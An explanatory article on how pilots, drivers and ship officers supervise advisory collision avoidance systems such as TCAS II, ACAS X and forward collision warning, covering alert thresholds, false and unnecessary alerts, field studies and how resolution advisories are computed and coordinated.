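# Human supervision of advisory collision avoidance systems on aircraft, cars and ships

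## What collision avoidance advice is and who acts on it

A collision avoidance system tracks nearby vehicles or obstacles, estimates whether a collision is coming, and intervenes while there is still time to prevent it. Some systems brake or steer by themselves. Advisory systems only warn a pilot, driver or ship's officer, or recommend a manoeuvre, which that person must carry out, reject or replace with a better one. Many airliners have carried advisory systems since the 1990s, and many cars and most large ships have some equivalent. An advisory system's value depends on its advice and on how the person responds, sometimes within a few seconds.

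### One encounter, from the cockpit

Suppose an airliner is flying level at 33,000 feet while another aircraft climbs towards it from ahead. Both carry TCAS II, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System found on most airliners. About 48 seconds before the two would pass closest, a recorded voice announces "Traffic, traffic" and the other aircraft becomes an amber circle on the traffic display. This alert is a traffic advisory (TA). The US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance to operators, *Operational Use of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* (2024), describes what the crew should do next. The pilot flying keeps flying and prepares for a possible further alert. The other pilot, who monitors the instruments, uses the display to help find the traffic by eye. Neither manoeuvres on the TA alone.

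If the paths still converge, the circle turns into a red square about 35 seconds before the closest approach, and the voice announces "Climb, climb". This is a resolution advisory (RA). On the vertical speed indicator, a green arc marks the rate of climb to fly, and red arcs mark the rates to avoid. The pilot flying disconnects the autopilot if necessary, raises the nose (by about 2 degrees at Mach 0.80) and normally climbs at 1,500 feet per minute. The FAA expects the pilot to begin responding within five seconds. Meanwhile, the two TCAS units have exchanged messages so that the other crew receives an advisory in the opposite vertical direction.

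The manoeuvre is fairly gentle. An aircraft that begins a quarter-g pull-up five seconds after the alert and then climbs at 1,500 feet per minute (25 feet per second) gains roughly 700 feet in the 35 seconds. At low altitude TCAS II may issue an RA only 15 seconds ahead. The same response then gains about 210 feet, and every further second of delay reduces the gain by another 25 feet. Crews seldom need the full 700 feet, because TCAS II weakens the advisory, typically to "Level off, level off", once it computes that the vertical gap will be large enough. *Appreciating Value* (Rosenkrans, 2011), an article on earlier FAA guidance, put the typical departure from the assigned altitude at 300 to 500 feet.

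The air traffic controller is at first unaware of this, as Rosenkrans also noted. The crew has to report it by radio, and the draft of the FAA's *Operational Use of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* gives the wording: the name of the control facility, the aircraft's identification and "TCAS RA". The controller should then acknowledge the report and not try to change the aircraft's flight path, according to *Interaction ATC and Pilots during an ACAS event* (2002), a safety leaflet from the European air traffic management programme. When the danger has passed, the voice announces "Clear of conflict", and the crew returns to its assigned altitude and informs the controller.

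When two aircraft close vertically at a high rate, the RA can arrive with no TA before it.

### Warning, recommending and acting

The European Union's (2011) regulation on airborne collision avoidance defined a TA as an indication that the proximity of another aircraft is a potential threat, and an RA as an indication "recommending a manoeuvre", or a limit on manoeuvring, to provide or keep separation. A system that only warns leaves the person to choose a response. Examples are forward collision warning in cars and TCAS I, a simpler relative of TCAS II that issues only TAs. TCAS II and decision support software on ships recommend a response, so the person's main task becomes carrying it out.

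Other systems act on their own, such as automatic emergency braking, which applies a car's brakes without waiting for the driver. Some airliners combine advice and automatic action, because their autopilots can fly the RA. TCAS II computes the same advice as it would for a pilot to fly, but the pilot watches the autopilot carry it out and takes over if it fails to.

The FAA notes that a resolution advisory (RA), despite its name, generally requires an immediate response from the crew. A traffic advisory (TA) generally requires immediate awareness and possibly a later response.

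### The equipment

TCAS II exists because air traffic control and pilots' eyesight sometimes both fail. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) traces the US requirement to two midair collisions, over San Diego in 1978 and Cerritos, California, in 1986. Afterwards, regulators wanted a device that would work in parallel with controllers and guide crews directly. The *ACAS Guide* (2025) from EUROCONTROL, the European air navigation organisation, describes TCAS II as a last-resort safety net independent of air traffic control. It sends radio interrogations to the transponders of nearby aircraft, works out their range, bearing and altitude from the replies, and recommends only vertical manoeuvres. International rules require such a system on airliners with more than 19 passenger seats or a take-off mass above 5,700 kilograms.

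Automatic Dependent Surveillance-Broadcast (ADS-B) is a second source of position data. An aircraft with ADS-B Out regularly transmits its position, usually taken from satellite navigation, and an aircraft with ADS-B In receives those transmissions. Collision avoidance systems can use the broadcasts to follow distant traffic with fewer interrogations. The FAA specifies that the systems issue RAs only against aircraft that they are actively interrogating and that report their altitude, so they do not base an RA on broadcasts alone.

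ACAS X, the family of systems succeeding TCAS II, replaces its hand-written rules with a table of penalty scores that the designers optimised in advance. ACAS Xa is the version for airliners. An added mode, ACAS Xo, reduces unwanted alerts on approaches to parallel runways, and ACAS Xr will serve helicopters. The international provisions for Xa and Xo became applicable in November 2022 under *Amendment 91 to Annex 10 Volume IV*, issued by ICAO, the United Nations' civil aviation agency. A rule published in February 2025 accepts either ACAS Xa or the latest TCAS II, version 7.1, on larger turbine aeroplanes (European Union, 2025). Pilots will notice little difference in the advice itself, but according to the FAA they should receive fewer RAs for equivalent protection.

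Forward collision warning uses radar, a camera or both to measure the distance to the vehicle ahead and how fast the gap is closing. If a frontal collision looks likely, it sounds a tone, lights a symbol or vibrates the seat or steering wheel. It does not brake or tell the driver whether to brake or swerve. Many cars combine it with automatic emergency braking, so the car may brake by itself after the warning.

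On a ship's bridge, the automatic radar plotting aid tracks the echoes of other vessels and calculates how close each will come, and when. It raises an alarm if the results fall below limits set by the officer of the watch, who is in charge of navigation during that period of duty. A trial-manoeuvre function shows how a proposed change of course or speed would affect the distances from all the tracked ships. Decision support systems propose the change themselves, often on the assumption that the other ships will hold their course and speed.

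### Terms and measures

All of these systems depend on some estimate of the closest point of approach (CPA), the smallest distance two vehicles will reach if neither changes course or speed. If **r** is the other vehicle's position relative to one's own and **v** is its relative velocity, the closest approach occurs at t = −(**r**·**v**)/(**v**·**v**), and the distance at that moment is the length of **r** + t**v**. The calculation is easy, but it assumes that neither vehicle turns, climbs or slows. That assumption is often wrong, which causes much of the difficulty of giving good advice.

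Midair collisions are too rare to be a practical measure, so engineers count near midair collisions (NMACs) in simulated encounters. An NMAC occurs when two aircraft pass within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other. Because these distances are fixed, a simulation can treat each aircraft as a point and ignore its wings and tail. Katz and colleagues cite an estimate that fewer than one NMAC in ten would be an actual collision. The term is broader when applied to pilots' reports. In the FAA draft, it includes any event in which a pilot reports that a collision hazard existed, so counts from pilot reports and simulations are not comparable.

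The risk ratio is the probability of an NMAC with the system divided by the probability without it. A ratio of 1 means the system makes no difference, and lower is better. Katz and colleagues report simulation estimates that TCAS II cuts the risk of a midair collision by a factor of about 8 when one aircraft has it (a ratio of roughly 0.13) and about 62 when both have it and respond to their RAs (roughly 0.016). The second estimate depends on both crews responding as well as on the equipment.

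*Compliance* is doing what the system advises when it alerts, and *reliance* is assuming that all is well when it is silent. *Override* is deciding not to follow an advisory, or to act against it. A crew that complies with every advisory can still rely too much on the system. TCAS II cannot detect an aircraft without a working transponder, and it never issues a resolution advisory (RA) against one that does not report its altitude, however close it comes. A crew that ignores an RA gives up its own protection, but manoeuvring the opposite way may bring the two aircraft closer together. ICAO warns that this is particularly true when the other aircraft is following a coordinated RA.

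Alerts can also be false or unnecessary. A false alert occurs when there is no real threat, as when a TCAS unit mistakes its own aircraft's transponder for an intruder at the same position. An unnecessary alert concerns a real object in a situation the crew judges safe, such as an aircraft on a correctly flown parallel approach. Pilots and engineers often call this a nuisance alert. The FAA objects to the term, arguing that the system is operating as designed and the crew should still comply.

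### Aircraft, cars and ships compared

Speed and distance explain much of the difference between the three settings. Two jets closing head-on at 900 knots cover 10 nautical miles in 40 seconds. Two ships closing at 30 knots take 20 minutes to cover the same distance. A car approaching a stationary vehicle at 20 metres per second (72 kilometres per hour) covers 60 metres in 3 seconds.

Aircraft, ships and cars also differ in how their manoeuvres are coordinated. Two TCAS II units coordinate by data link which aircraft goes up and which goes down. Ships follow the COLREGs, the international regulations for preventing collisions at sea, which assign duties according to the ships' relative positions. For instance, when two power-driven ships cross, the one that has the other on its starboard side must keep out of the way. Each officer can therefore expect the other to act in a certain way, but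 no machine has confirmed that the other will. Forward collision warnings in cars have no data link, and no rule settles which way each car will swerve.

| | Aircraft: TCAS II and ACAS Xa | Cars: forward collision warning | Ships: plotting aids and decision support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time available | Tens of seconds. FAA: 15 to 35 seconds from RA to closest approach under TCAS II | A few seconds: 3 seconds for 60 metres at 20 metres per second | Many minutes: 20 minutes for 10 nautical miles at 30 knots |
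| User's training | Rosenkrans: classroom study, then practice against simulated advisories | A driving licence, usually with no instruction in the particular system | Professional certificate, including radar plotting and the COLREGs |
| Other vehicle's manoeuvre coordinated? | Katz and colleagues: yes, by data link, if both aircraft have a suitable system | No | By the COLREGs, with no automatic agreement between the two ships' systems |
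| Is the advice binding? | FAA: crews should comply at once, with narrow exceptions | No; the warning prescribes no manoeuvre | No; the COLREGs bind the officer whatever the software proposes |
| Who else gives instructions? | EATMP: the controller, who stops directing the flight path during an RA | Nobody in the moment, apart from signs, signals and police | The master, a harbour or coastal pilot if aboard, and in some waters a shore traffic service |

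### What supervision means

Supervising an advisory system means monitoring it, carrying out its advice and keeping the right to refuse. The FAA holds that collision avoidance equipment does not change or reduce the crew's responsibility and authority for a safe flight. It accepts few reasons for not following a resolution advisory (RA): the manoeuvre may endanger the aircraft, the crew has the threat definitely in sight and can ensure separation from it, or a stall, windshear or terrain warning takes priority.

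The pilot has poor means of checking the advice. The traffic display shows bearing too inaccurately to serve as a test, and two aircraft converging at a right angle can appear on it to be converging at 45 degrees. Looking outside is not much more reliable, since the aircraft in view may not be the one that triggered the alert, and a heavy aircraft flying slowly with its nose up can look as if it is climbing when it is level. TCAS II also has finer and more current altitude data than the controller. The FAA concedes that crews may have no time to determine whether a resolution advisory (RA) is false, and expects them to respond within two and a half seconds if the advice reverses from climb to descend.

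Much of a pilot's supervision happens outside the few seconds available to respond to a resolution advisory (RA). Before an encounter, the pilot keeps the transponder reporting altitude and leaves the system in the mode that allows RAs. During one, the pilot flies the advice accurately and notices when it changes. Afterwards, the crew can report an RA that seemed suspicious, so that investigators can do the checks the crew had no time for.

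Unlike pilots, few drivers have ever practised responding to a collision warning, but they can confirm the hazard more easily. It is usually straight ahead, and one look at the road can be enough. That look takes up part of the few seconds in which the driver needs to brake. Only the ship's officer normally has time to review a recommendation before acting on it. An officer who doubts a proposed turn can run it as a trial manoeuvre on the plotting aid, check it against the COLREGs, call the master, and still have time to choose a different manoeuvre.

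## Setting the alert threshold when real collisions are rare

A collision avoidance system measures an indicator of collision risk, such as the predicted miss distance or the time left before impact, and alerts when the measurement crosses a limit. Choosing that limit is difficult mainly because most situations that look like the start of a collision end harmlessly.

### Hits, misses and false alarms

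Signal detection theory distinguishes four outcomes: a hit (an alert about a real threat), a miss (no alert about a real threat), a false alarm (an alert without a threat) and a correct rejection (no alert and no threat). It counts both false and unnecessary alerts as false alarms.

The hit rate is the share of threats that trigger an alert, and the false alarm rate is the share of harmless situations that do. Raising the alert threshold lowers both rates, so the system gives fewer false alarms but misses more threats. For example, a car slowing to turn off the road produces radar readings similar to those of a car stopping in the lane for a second or two. A system that alerts early enough to help with stopping cars will therefore also alert for some turning ones. Only better information, such as data from a more accurate sensor, can reduce both false alarms and misses.

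The probability that an alert is real depends on the hit rate, the false alarm rate and the base rate, which is the share of situations that contain a threat. If *p* is the base rate, *h* the hit rate and *f* the false alarm rate, the share of alerts that are real is *ph* / (*ph* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

Suppose a threat exists in 1 of every 10,000 situations, and a system detects 99% of threats with a false alarm rate of 1%. A million situations contain 100 threats, and the system alerts for 99 of them. It also alerts in 1% of the 999,900 harmless situations, which adds 9,999 false alarms, so only about 1 alert in 100 is real. To raise that to about half, the designer must cut the false alarms to roughly 100, a rate of about 1 in 10,000 harmless situations.

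Moving the threshold that far makes the system miss many more threats. If the measurements for threats and for harmless situations follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold strict enough to cut the false alarm rate from 1% to 0.01% also lowers the hit rate from 99% to about 82%. The system then misses about 18 threats in every 100 instead of one. Keeping the hit rate at 99% would require a measurement for which the two curves are about 30% further apart.

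Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba (1997) applied this reasoning to cars in *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems*. Collision warnings were becoming feasible thanks to cheap radars, low-noise sensors and accurate algorithms, but practical constraints still made perfect detection hard, and imperfect detection raises the false alarm rate. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* (2007) cites their paper for the point that when hazards are rare, a designer who insists on few misses has to accept more false alarms.

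A correctly chosen alert threshold can still produce mostly false alarms. If a missed collision is 1,000 times as harmful as a needless alert, and an alert would prevent the collision, alerting does less expected harm than not alerting whenever the probability of a threat exceeds about 1 in 1,000. Most alerts near that threshold will be false alarms.

This calculation leaves out the effect of earlier alerts on the user. After many false alarms, people may start to ignore the system, which psychologists call the cry-wolf effect. If a system detects 99% of threats but users act on only 60% of its alerts, it helps in 59 cases out of 100. A stricter system that detects 90%, and whose users act on 80% of its alerts, helps in 72. These response rates are invented, but *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* cites a 1985 analysis that similarly concluded that a person with an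 alarm outperforms a person alone only if the false alarm rate is fairly low.

### How often road warnings are real

Field studies can measure what share of alerts were real, but they rarely measure the false alarm rate, because nobody counts the harmless situations in which a system correctly gave no alert.

Seaman, Gershon and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Associations between Forward Collision Warning Severity and Driving Context*, rated the severity of 2,033 forward collision warnings in two car models. Analysts judged a crash "possible and imminent" in 9 of them, or about 1 in 226. In 151 more, a crash was possible but the driver had time to respond. Most of the warnings, 1,835, were unnecessary because a crash was unlikely, and the other 38 were false because no relevant vehicle was present.

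Imminent crashes accounted for 4 of 1,790 warnings (0.2%) in the Range Rover Evoque and 5 of 243 (2.1%) in the Volvo S90. The Volvo also had a larger share of warnings without a relevant vehicle, 9.5% against 0.8%. The alert thresholds may differ, but so may the sensors, roads and drivers, and nine imminent crashes are too few to rank the cars.

Heavy trucks supply a much larger sample. *Using Naturalistic Data to Evaluate Heavy Vehicle Crash Avoidance Systems Performance*, by Svenson, Grove and colleagues, followed 150 tractor-trailers from seven US fleets on their normal routes between 2013 and 2015. Each truck carried one of two brands of system, and together they produced 885,241 activations, including 410,590 lane departure warnings. The researchers reviewed about 6,000 activations on video. They classed an activation as a response to a safety-critical event if the driver had to brake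 or steer immediately to avoid a crash or something similar, as false if an invalid object had triggered it, such as a road sign or a vehicle in another lane, and as advisory if the object was valid but no immediate response was necessary.

| Activation | Number recorded | Responded to a safety-critical event (brand A / brand B) | False (brand A / brand B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following distance alert | 463,818 | 0.6% / 0.1% | 3% / 0.7% |
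| Stationary object alert | 8,604 | 0% / 0% | 98% / 97% |
| Impact alert | 1,965 | 9% / 15% | 4% / 15% |
| Automatic emergency braking | 264 | 31% / 60% | 0.4% / 27% |

Overpasses, overhead signs and guardrails on curves set off many of the stationary object alerts. These alerts are about as urgent as impact alerts, and Svenson and colleagues worried that drivers might not know which of the two they were hearing. At the hourly rates in the study, if the two types are counted together, roughly 1 in 100 of brand A's urgent warnings concerns a safety-critical event, and roughly 1 in 30 of brand B's. The impact alert alone is much more accurate than that, but a driver who cannot tell the two apart would also blame it for the stationary object alert's errors.

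Stationary objects had caused the same trouble a decade earlier. The *Automotive Collision Avoidance System Field Operational Test Report* (2005), published by the US road safety agency NHTSA, describes a trial in which 96 members of the public used specially equipped Buicks as their own cars. Sixty-six of them had the final version of the warning algorithm and drove for one week with the system off and three weeks with it on. They received 1.1 imminent alerts per 100 miles, or about ten each.

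During manual driving, stationary objects that were never in the car's path triggered 36% of the imminent alerts. Another 32% involved a vehicle that shared the lane for only part of the approach, typically because it was turning off or the driver was about to pass it. Vehicles that stayed in the same lane triggered 27%, and drivers rated these alerts the most useful. Of 240 stationary-object alerts, one was justified by a vehicle stopped in the path. The analysts also examined 65 alerts in which the driver had been looking away, seemed startled, braked hard or steered, and considered 13 of them valuable.

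Forty-five per cent of the drivers said they would probably or definitely buy the warning feature with a new car, but most were unwilling to pay $1,000 for it. Many thought it would help other drivers more than themselves. They most often asked for fewer false and nuisance alerts. But NHTSA found no significant relation between the number of alerts drivers received and how well they accepted the system, so the number of alerts seems to matter less than what they are about.

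### Why kinds of error differ

Lees and Lee (2007), in *The influence of distraction and driving context on driver response*, tested this idea in a driving simulator. They divided 64 drivers aged 20 to 35 into four groups of 16. One group had no warning system, and another had a system that warned only of real hazards. The other two groups each received 17 warnings, of which 5 were real (29%), so their two systems were equally bad by the measures of signal detection theory.

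The twelve unneeded warnings differed only in timing between the unnecessary-alert and false-alert groups. In the unnecessary-alert group, each came with a harmless but visible event, such as a parked car adjusting its position or a vehicle ahead slowing to turn right. In the false-alert group, each sounded 100 metres before or after such an event, so that it seemed random. Half the drivers in every group also had to search for phrases on a touchscreen. The main drive lasted about 27 minutes.

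Drivers braked in response to 82% of the unnecessary alerts and 35% of the false ones. When a real hazard developed gradually, drivers who had received unnecessary alerts braked more often than any other group. Those who had received false alerts slowed less and had to swerve more often, much like drivers with no system. On a five-point scale, average trust was 3.8 with unnecessary alerts, 3.3 with the accurate system and 2.5 with false alerts. Lees and Lee concluded that designers should put more effort into eliminating false alerts than unnecessary ones.

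Their explanation is that a driver who sees a car pulling in and hears an unnecessary alert still learns what the system reacts to, while a driver who hears a random alert learns only that the system is unreliable.

The experiment supports the claim that false alerts are worse for trust than unnecessary ones. It gives weaker support to the idea that unnecessary alerts are good for trust. Drivers trusted both the accurate system and the one with unnecessary alerts significantly more than the one with false alerts, but Lees and Lee describe trust in the first two as similar. In the final event, when a parked car suddenly pulled out, the type of system made no significant difference. The study had low statistical power, and warnings came far more often than on real roads.

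Longer use may also change the result, because an alert that is informative at first may become annoying with repetition. Drivers in the NHTSA trial had their warnings for three weeks. Many of the warnings were understandable, triggered by a car that was turning off or that the driver was about to pass, but the drivers still generally considered them a nuisance.

### What misses do to reliance

The distinction between compliance and reliance suggests that false alerts and misses affect users differently. People comply less after false alerts because they learn that an alert may mean nothing. After misses, they learn that silence may not mean safety, so they rely on the system less and watch the road or sky more. If so, a designer could choose between the two errors by asking whether reduced compliance or reduced reliance would be less harmful.

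The first half of this has good support, because false alerts did reduce compliance in the simulator. The second half is harder to test. Lees and Lee acknowledged that a precise test would need warning systems that sometimes miss a hazard, and theirs never did. Without misses, reaction times are hard to interpret, because too much reliance and too little compliance can both delay a driver's response. Among undistracted drivers, those with the accurate system released the accelerator later than those with no system, perhaps because they had begun to wait for the tone. Drivers with false alerts were also slow, but perhaps because they doubted the tone and checked for themselves.

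In earlier experiments that Lees and Lee review, people lost trust in an automated aid and relied on it less when it missed a target they could easily see themselves, even if it was better than they were at finding difficult ones. The effect of a miss therefore depends on whether anyone notices it. A driver who brakes early for an obvious hazard may never learn whether the system would have warned, so drivers can come to rely on an accurate system more than they should.

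Evidence from longer use is inconclusive. In the later truck study, Svenson and colleagues found little sign that drivers adapted to their systems over months. With one brand, however, following gaps shrank by about a quarter of a second in the early weeks. That could reflect growing reliance, but the analysis did not account for changes in weather, routes or traffic. Distinguishing the two kinds of damage is useful when thinking about a design, but a designer should not assume that false alerts have no effect on reliance or that misses have no effect on compliance.

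### Unnecessary advisories in the air

Many unnecessary alerts in aircraft result from a mismatch between two sets of rules. *Characterization and Analysis of Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance Resolution Advisories* (Olszta and Olson, 2011), a study from MIT Lincoln Laboratory, examined 36,689 resolution advisories (RAs) that ground radars recorded in 2008 and 2009 around Boston, Philadelphia, New York and Dallas and in Southern California. The study used ICAO's definition, under which an RA is unnecessary if the system worked to its specification but there was no risk of collision.

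About 66% of the RAs involved aircraft that passed roughly 500 feet apart vertically. In US airspace, that is normal, legal spacing between an aircraft flying under instrument flight rules, as airliners do, and one flying under visual flight rules, whose pilot looks out for other traffic. But TCAS II's vertical threshold for issuing an RA is at least 600 feet, so two aircraft spaced this way will trigger an alert if they also come close enough horizontally, even when everyone is flying correctly.

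A further 7% occurred when an aircraft levelled off 1,000 feet above or below another, which is the standard spacing under instrument flight rules. TCAS II projects the current climb or descent in a straight line and has no information about the altitude at which the crew intends to level off. If an aircraft is climbing at 3,000 feet per minute with 500 feet to go before its assigned altitude, and another aircraft is 1,000 feet above that altitude, TCAS II projects that they will be level with each other in 30 seconds. These RAs clustered at particular points on the arrival and departure routes of busy airports such as Los Angeles and Dallas/Fort Worth.

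Together the two patterns account for nearly three quarters of the RAs. This is an upper estimate of the unnecessary RAs in those patterns, because a computer sorted the encounters by their geometry, which does not show whether each crew meant to pass at that distance. The burden on crews was also smaller than the total suggests. In 90% of the encounters between two level aircraft 500 feet apart, the RA only required the pilots to keep their present vertical speed. About 15% of all the RAs linked to normal spacing called for a climb or descent.

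Olszta and Olson warned against simply removing these alerts. The designers of TCAS II deliberately set the threshold so that level aircraft 500 feet apart vertically would receive the mild advisory. If the lower aircraft starts climbing at 1,500 feet per minute, it covers the gap in 20 seconds, but the advisory has already warned the upper crew not to descend. Some of the alerts that look unnecessary in a record of safe outcomes therefore protected crews against a mistake that did not happen.

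Better information could still remove some RAs without moving the threshold. Most of the other aircraft in these encounters reported their altitude only in 100-foot steps, which makes their vertical movement harder to track, and the study suggests that improved tracking might lower the RA rate. Changing the logic is harder. Katz and colleagues note that even small changes to the TCAS II rules require extensive analysis before approval, which is one reason for moving to ACAS X.

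### The false alerts near Washington in March 2025

On 1 March 2025, several crews approaching Reagan National Airport in Washington received RAs that officials later described as false. A fatal midair collision had occurred near the airport a month earlier. In a letter, two members of the U.S. House of Representatives (2025) counted ten RAs and three abandoned landings during the first week of March. *Unknown Target* (Longo, Ratto and colleagues, 2026) reconstructed the events of 1 March from public flight data and radio recordings. It found that ten aircraft were involved within about three hours, that eight of them received RAs, and that three landings were abandoned.

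Hoag and Sirigu, in *DCA TCAS Anomalies Explained*, an analysis by the flight surveillance company Aireon, found that every alert was for an unidentified aircraft at exactly 2,300 feet, regardless of the altitude of the aircraft receiving it. That ruled out a known fault in which TCAS II mistakes its own aircraft for an intruder. The area normally has fewer than three resolution advisories a month.

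The source of the signal is disputed. According to the U.S. House of Representatives letter, the FAA analyzed the radio spectrum and traced the alerts to a counter-drone system that the Secret Service had operated outside agreed limits and without notifying the FAA. Senator Ted Cruz said the equipment used a frequency similar to that of the aircraft's warning systems (Fortune, 2025). The Secret Service denied involvement, according to Flying's *Secret Service Denies Involvement in False TCAS Alerts*. Longo and colleagues argue instead that the pattern fits a deliberate attack, in which someone transmits the replies of an aircraft that does not exist. They also write that the FAA has given no official explanation, but Shepardson (2025), in *Secret Service, Navy Counter-Drone Technology Testing Led to Faulty Cockpit Alerts*, attributes the counter-drone explanation to both the FAA and Cruz.

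The counter-drone explanation is better supported because it is based on FAA measurements. But the letter's source for those measurements is a private briefing, and a constant altitude of 2,300 feet is consistent with either kind of transmitter.

A different threshold would not have solved this problem. The signals looked like a nearby aircraft to TCAS II, and any setting that ignored them would probably have ignored a real aircraft in the same position. For one morning, the share of RAs at that airport caused by real threats fell close to zero. The crews could not have known this, because nothing in the cockpit showed it, and their instructions were to comply with RAs.

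### What a designer can change

The most direct way to reduce unnecessary alerts is to alert later. Many apparent threats resolve themselves in the extra time, as the car ahead turns off or the climbing aircraft levels out. But drivers with less time and distance are less likely to avoid the hazard, as Jones points out in *Approaches to Enhance Driver Situational Assessment Aids*. Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second towards a stationary vehicle. If the driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 6 metres per second squared, the car needs about 63 metres to stop. A warning at that distance is just early enough, but if it comes one second later, only 43 metres remain and the car hits the vehicle at about 15 metres per second (56 kilometres per hour).

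Graded alerts avoid relying on a single threshold. A mild alert comes early, when the evidence is weak, and a stronger one follows if the danger grows. TCAS II does this with its TAs and RAs. The truck systems also graded their alerts, and this largely worked, since more urgent alerts about moving vehicles more often concerned safety-critical events. The drawback was the number of alerts. In 70 hours of driving, truck drivers received hundreds of following distance alerts but only one or two impact alerts. Grading also fails if users cannot tell the levels apart, so choosing sounds and vibrations is part of setting the thresholds.

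Context filters suppress or delay alerts in situations that usually turn out harmless. The Volpe Center, a US government transport research centre, described a system that would delay the warning when the driver is attending to the vehicle ahead, and mute it when the driver is about to pass and the next lane is open. Such filters could use a difference found in the truck data. In about four fifths of the advisory impact alerts and braking activations, the truck was approaching or passing a vehicle in a controlled way, whereas most of the safety-critical ones began with an action by the other vehicle. Altitude limits on aircraft alerts are a similar filter.

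Any filter that removes false alerts can also remove a needed one. If the system mutes the tone because the driver is looking at the car ahead, the driver may still be thinking about something else. If it mutes the tone because the next lane is open, that lane may then close. The NHTSA report recommended dropping alerts about objects that the radar had never detected moving, which would have removed over a third of the imminent alerts in manual driving. But the system would also have given no warning about a car that had stopped before the radar detected it. Lees and Lee add that as a system becomes more complex and adaptive, its remaining errors may be harder for drivers to understand, and may therefore harm trust more than the simpler errors they replaced.

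The last option is to let users choose. Drivers in the NHTSA trial could select from six sensitivity levels for the early, cautionary display, but could not change the timing of the imminent alert. They used the whole range and typically changed the setting about thirty times in three weeks. Younger drivers tended to prefer low sensitivity and older drivers high. This lets drivers reduce the annoyance while the designer keeps control of the imminent alert.

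Half the trucks had a button that silenced lane departure warnings for 15 minutes, intended for roads with unclear markings. Of the 74 drivers with usable data, 69% never used it or used it less than once every two hours. But 13% pressed it more than twice an hour, and some of them kept the warnings off almost permanently by pressing the button again whenever its colour showed that the system was back on. Others silenced the warnings so that a co-driver could sleep, a reasonable use that the designers had not planned for.

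## Computing a manoeuvre for a human who may respond late or wrongly

Once an encounter crosses the alert threshold, the system recommends a manoeuvre. The best choice depends partly on how the pilot will fly it. A climb that clears the other aircraft if it starts in five seconds may fail if it starts in twelve. TCAS II uses a single prediction of the pilot's response. ACAS X allows for a range of response times, but its designers also had to choose that range in advance.

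### How TCAS II chooses an advisory

TCAS II interrogates another aircraft every five seconds, or every second if the threat is greater, according to Katz and colleagues. The replies contain the other aircraft's altitude, rounded to 25 or 100 feet, but not its vertical speed. TCAS II estimates the vertical speed from successive altitudes, using a filter that predicts the next altitude and then corrects for part of the error. When the other aircraft suddenly starts to climb or levels off, the estimate lags briefly.

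TCAS II divides the distance between the aircraft by their closing speed. For aircraft 8.75 nautical miles apart and closing at 900 knots, the result is 35 seconds. This measure fails when two aircraft converge slowly, because they can be very close while the calculated time is still long. TCAS II therefore also applies a minimum distance. A separate test checks whether the aircraft are, or soon will be, close in altitude.

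TCAS II normally selects the warning time for a resolution advisory (RA) according to the aircraft's altitude band. ICAO's standard sets nominal warning times of 15, 20, 25, 30 and 35 seconds, and the system issues no RAs close to the ground. If both aircraft have TCAS II, each uses the longer of their two warning times, so aircraft on either side of a band boundary use the same one.

TCAS II calculates the vertical gap that a standard climb and a standard descent would each leave at the closest approach, and chooses the direction with the larger gap. It then issues the weakest advisory in that direction that provides the required gap. Both calculations assume that the pilot does nothing for five seconds and then accelerates at a quarter of g until the aircraft reaches the advised vertical speed.

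Suppose an aircraft is climbing at 1,500 feet per minute towards another that is flying level 500 feet above it, 25 seconds before they pass. If the first aircraft keeps climbing, it will pass only 125 feet above the other. A standard descent would put it about 720 feet below, so TCAS II selects the downward direction. Katz and colleagues use a required gap of 400 feet in a similar example. Limiting the climb to 500 feet per minute would leave about 190 feet and levelling off would leave about 335, both less than the required gap, so TCAS II advises a descent at 1,500 feet per minute.

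### What a late or wrong response costs

The height an aircraft gains by the closest approach is *v*(*T* − *d*) − *v*²/(2*a*), where *v* is the advised vertical speed, *T* the time left when the RA sounds, *d* the pilot's delay and *a* the acceleration. For example, a crew in level flight might receive an RA to climb at 1,500 feet per minute (25 feet per second) 25 seconds before the closest approach. If the pilot responds after 5 seconds, the aircraft has 20 seconds to climb. It would gain 500 feet at a constant 25 feet per second, but it gains about 39 feet less because it takes time to reach that speed, so the total is about 460 feet. If the pilot responds after 12 seconds, the aircraft gains about 285 feet.

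The table extends the example to two aircraft that start at the same altitude. The second crew receives an RA to descend and follows it after 5 seconds.

| What the first crew does | First aircraft's height change | Vertical gap at closest approach |
|---|---|---|
| Climbs after 5 seconds | +460 feet | 920 feet |
| Climbs after 12 seconds | +285 feet | 745 feet |
| Descends after 5 seconds, then corrects 5 seconds later | +130 feet | 590 feet |
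| Stays level | 0 | 460 feet |
| Descends after 5 seconds and keeps descending | −460 feet | 0 |

A crew that ignores its RA still passes 460 feet from the other aircraft, because the other crew is descending. But if it descends instead of climbing, the two aircraft stay at the same altitude until their closest approach.

A designer could plan for slower pilots by having the system issue the RA earlier. If a crew takes 12 seconds to respond, the system would have to issue the RA 32 seconds before the closest approach, instead of 25, for the aircraft to gain 460 feet. But earlier alerts would also produce more unnecessary RAs.

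### Coordinating and correcting the advice

The two crews in the table receive opposite advice because their TCAS II units coordinate. Each transponder has a unique address, and the unit with the lower address takes precedence. It selects its own direction and restricts the other unit's with a message such as "do not climb". Katz and colleagues note that a joint calculation for both aircraft could in principle find better pairs of manoeuvres, but it would need more communication and would be harder when the data are uncertain. ACAS X uses the same scheme, so it can coordinate with TCAS II.

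Coordination worked on 10 July 2026. *TCAS-Alarm über dem Atlantik* (2026) reported that an Iberia Airbus A321XLR and an Air Europa Boeing 787-9 were flying towards each other at 36,000 feet on the same airway near the Canary Islands. Both crews had clearance for that altitude, in oceanic airspace without radar coverage, according to Up in the Sky's *A321 en 787 vlogen op elkaar af boven Atlantische Oceaan* (2026). The Airbus crew received an RA to descend and went down 500 feet, while the Boeing crew received an RA to climb and went up 400. The total of 900 feet is close to the 920 in the table. Together the aircraft carried 472 people, according to Expresso das Ilhas' *Aviões quase colidiram nas Canárias. Um alarme evitou tragédia* (2026), and nobody was hurt.

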